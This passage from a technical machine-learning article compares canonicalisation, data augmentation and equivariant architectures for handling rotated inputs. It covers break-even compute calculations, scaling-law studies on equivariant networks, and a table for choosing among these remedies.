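A difference of 0.1 points is negligible. The combination gained about one point, which suggests the two methods mostly fix the same errors. Singhal and colleagues leave a rigorous study to future work, and a better-trained classifier might give different results. When Mondal and colleagues trained the larger ResNet50 from scratch on CIFAR10 with rotations of any angle, it reached 81.04% on C8 rotations without a canonicaliser.

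Combining canonicalisation with augmentation could still help. An approximate search often leaves a slight tilt or some blur, and training with small rotations and blur would make the classifier more tolerant of both. But training with the full range of rotations also makes the classifier's features less sensitive to pose, and a distance-based energy needs that sensitivity to find the upright view.

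### When canonicalisation is cheaper

Canonicalisation without training saves time at the start and loses some of it with every prediction. The break-even number of predictions is

N = (T_other - T_canon) / (c_canon - c_other)

where T is the preparation time, c is the time per prediction, "canon" stands for canonicalisation and "other" for the alternative.

TIED with the autoencoder energy took 50 minutes for 10,000 digits, or 0.3 seconds each. Kim and colleagues list a training time of 36 hours, or 129,600 seconds, for affConv. If TIED needs no preparation and affConv takes no time per prediction, their total computing times are equal at 129,600 / 0.3 = 432,000 predictions, and TIED uses less time below that number.

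Neither assumption is quite true. The autoencoder needs training, and if that takes six hours, the break-even point falls from 432,000 images to 360,000. If instead affConv needs 0.1 seconds per image, it rises to 648,000. The calculation also leaves out the time spent choosing settings and designing layers, and any difference in hardware.

The break-even calculation also counts all computing time equally, although a user may not. The 36 hours of training happen once, before anyone is waiting for an answer, whereas TIED delays every answer. A gate would avoid this delay for most inputs. If it sends only one input in ten to the search, the average time falls to about 0.03 seconds per input and the break-even point rises to 4.32 million inputs.

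The choice of alternative is a larger problem, because augmentation handles the same distortions and may need much less than 36 hours of training for a small digit classifier. The table shows how many predictions each search can make in one hour, the assumed length of a training run. The search times come from two different graphics processors.

| Search | Time per input | Predictions per hour of training saved |
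|---|---|---|
| Random search with refinement, digits | 0.89 ms | 4 million |
| Random search with refinement, sketches | 5.82 ms | 620,000 |
| Random search with refinement, 3D objects | 35.84 ms | 100,000 |
| TIED with autoencoder energy, digits | 0.3 s | 12,000 |
| FoCal's search, digits | 2.5 s | 1,400 |

The random search times come from Lindner and colleagues and are for searches scored by logit energy. Their nearest-neighbour scores were more accurate but take up to about 1.9 times as long on small networks. The fast searches can be used for a long time before their extra inference time exceeds the training time saved, but they were much less accurate than augmentation in the same study. The saving is therefore useful only to someone who can accept the lower accuracy or cannot retrain.

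Large pretrained models take far longer to retrain than small ones, which makes FoCal compare better with augmentation. If adapting SAM through augmentation took 1,000 hours on one graphics processor, FoCal could process about 3.8 million photographs in that time at 0.94 seconds each. A trained canonicaliser would do better than either, because it needs only a short training run and added between 1.3% and 7.3% to the time per prediction in the tests on SAM.

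### Do equivariant architectures keep their advantage at scale?

A common argument against equivariant architectures is that a large enough network can learn the symmetry from data. Early evidence for this came from *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, a 2022 study of vision models, which found that more data, larger models and modern training methods reduced equivariance errors more than an architectural fix did. The learned equivariance was weaker on test images than on training images, and weaker still on out-of-distribution images, which canonicalisation is meant to help with.

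*How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (2022) compared augmentation with invariant architectures. Augmentation was better at small scales, but the benefits of the two changed in opposite directions as scale increased, so extrapolating from small experiments such as the CIFAR10 test is risky.

Brehmer and colleagues studied a physics task with exact symmetry, predicting how colliding solid objects move. They trained a standard transformer and an equivariant one with budgets between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ operations. The equivariant model had about half the error of the standard one at every budget. When training data were scarce, augmentation made the standard transformer as data-efficient as the equivariant one, if training repeated the examples enough times.

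The equivariant model's advantage may be smaller in practice. Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations, but two models with the same count could differ by up to a factor of ten in real training time, partly because the equivariant model used the hardware less efficiently. By their fitted curve, ten times as much computation lowers the standard transformer's error by a factor of 1.85. In the worst case, the slower training would therefore cancel nearly all of the advantage.

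Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage grows with scale. They trained networks on up to 34 million examples to predict the energy of molecules and the forces on their atoms. The error fell roughly in proportion to C^(-γ), where C is the training computation, so a larger γ means faster improvement.

| Network | γ | Reduction in error with 10 times the computation |
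|---|---|---|
| No built-in rotation symmetry | 0.142 | 28% |
| EGNN, equivariant with simple vectors | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC, uses distances and angles | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN, equivariant with more detailed features | 0.403 | 60% |

The ratio between the errors of the first and last networks grows by a factor of 1.8 with each tenfold increase in computation. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also measured training time on the same hardware, and the equivariant networks still improved faster. This answers the main objection to the earlier study, at least for these networks.

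Augmentation didn't close the gap. With only 1% of the data and 100 passes through it, augmentation kept the unconstrained network from overfitting, but γ stayed at about 0.14. Averaging predictions over rotated copies at test time lowered the error by a constant factor, and the benefit soon levelled off with more copies. Penalising inconsistent predictions during training didn't raise γ either.

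The four networks differ in more than their symmetry, so we can't attribute the whole difference in the table to equivariance. For example, GemNet-OC combines information from four atoms at a time, while EGNN combines it from two. Comparing versions of eSEN leaves fewer other differences. Giving eSEN more detailed equivariant features raised γ, which shows the value of richer equivariance but not of equivariance itself.

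Ngo and Ravanbakhsh didn't test canonicalisation or frame averaging, and a canonicaliser may not show the same improvement with scale. A molecule may, for example, contain two identical rings at different angles. Equivariant layers process both rings with the same weights and obtain matching features. A canonicaliser rotates the whole molecule, so the rings stay at different angles to each other and the main network must learn to recognise the ring at each angle. This may partly explain why RECON helped so little with rotated molecules.

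The argument for equivariant architectures is weaker for photographs, because the strongest available models are ordinary networks with expensive pretraining, which a canonicaliser can use unchanged. An equivariant network would first have to match their accuracy on upright images.

### Choosing a remedy

The table gives a starting point for common situations. When most inputs are already in the usual pose, a gate can reduce the harm and the average running time of any test-time method.

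| Situation | Remedy to try first | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled data, known transformations, and a network that is practical to retrain | Data augmentation | A longer training run |
| A scientific model to train from scratch, with an exact symmetry such as 3D rotation | Equivariant architecture | Specialised layers and more computation per weight |
| A large fixed network, sideways or upside-down inputs, and upright training images | Trained canonicaliser | A short training run and a few per cent more time per prediction |
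| A fixed classifier that handles most rotations fairly well, with no reliable energy | Averaging over C4 or C8 | Four or eight runs per prediction |
| A pretrained network open to fine-tuning, and a need for exact equivariance to a small group | Equivariant fine-tuning | One run per group member, in training and in use |
| A fixed network, several continuous transformations, and access to features and some training images | Random search with a distance-based score | About 60 evaluations per input and lower accuracy than retraining |
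| Small, uniform images with severe distortions, and no need for quick answers | TIED with a generative model as the energy | Thousands of gradients per image and a generative model to train |
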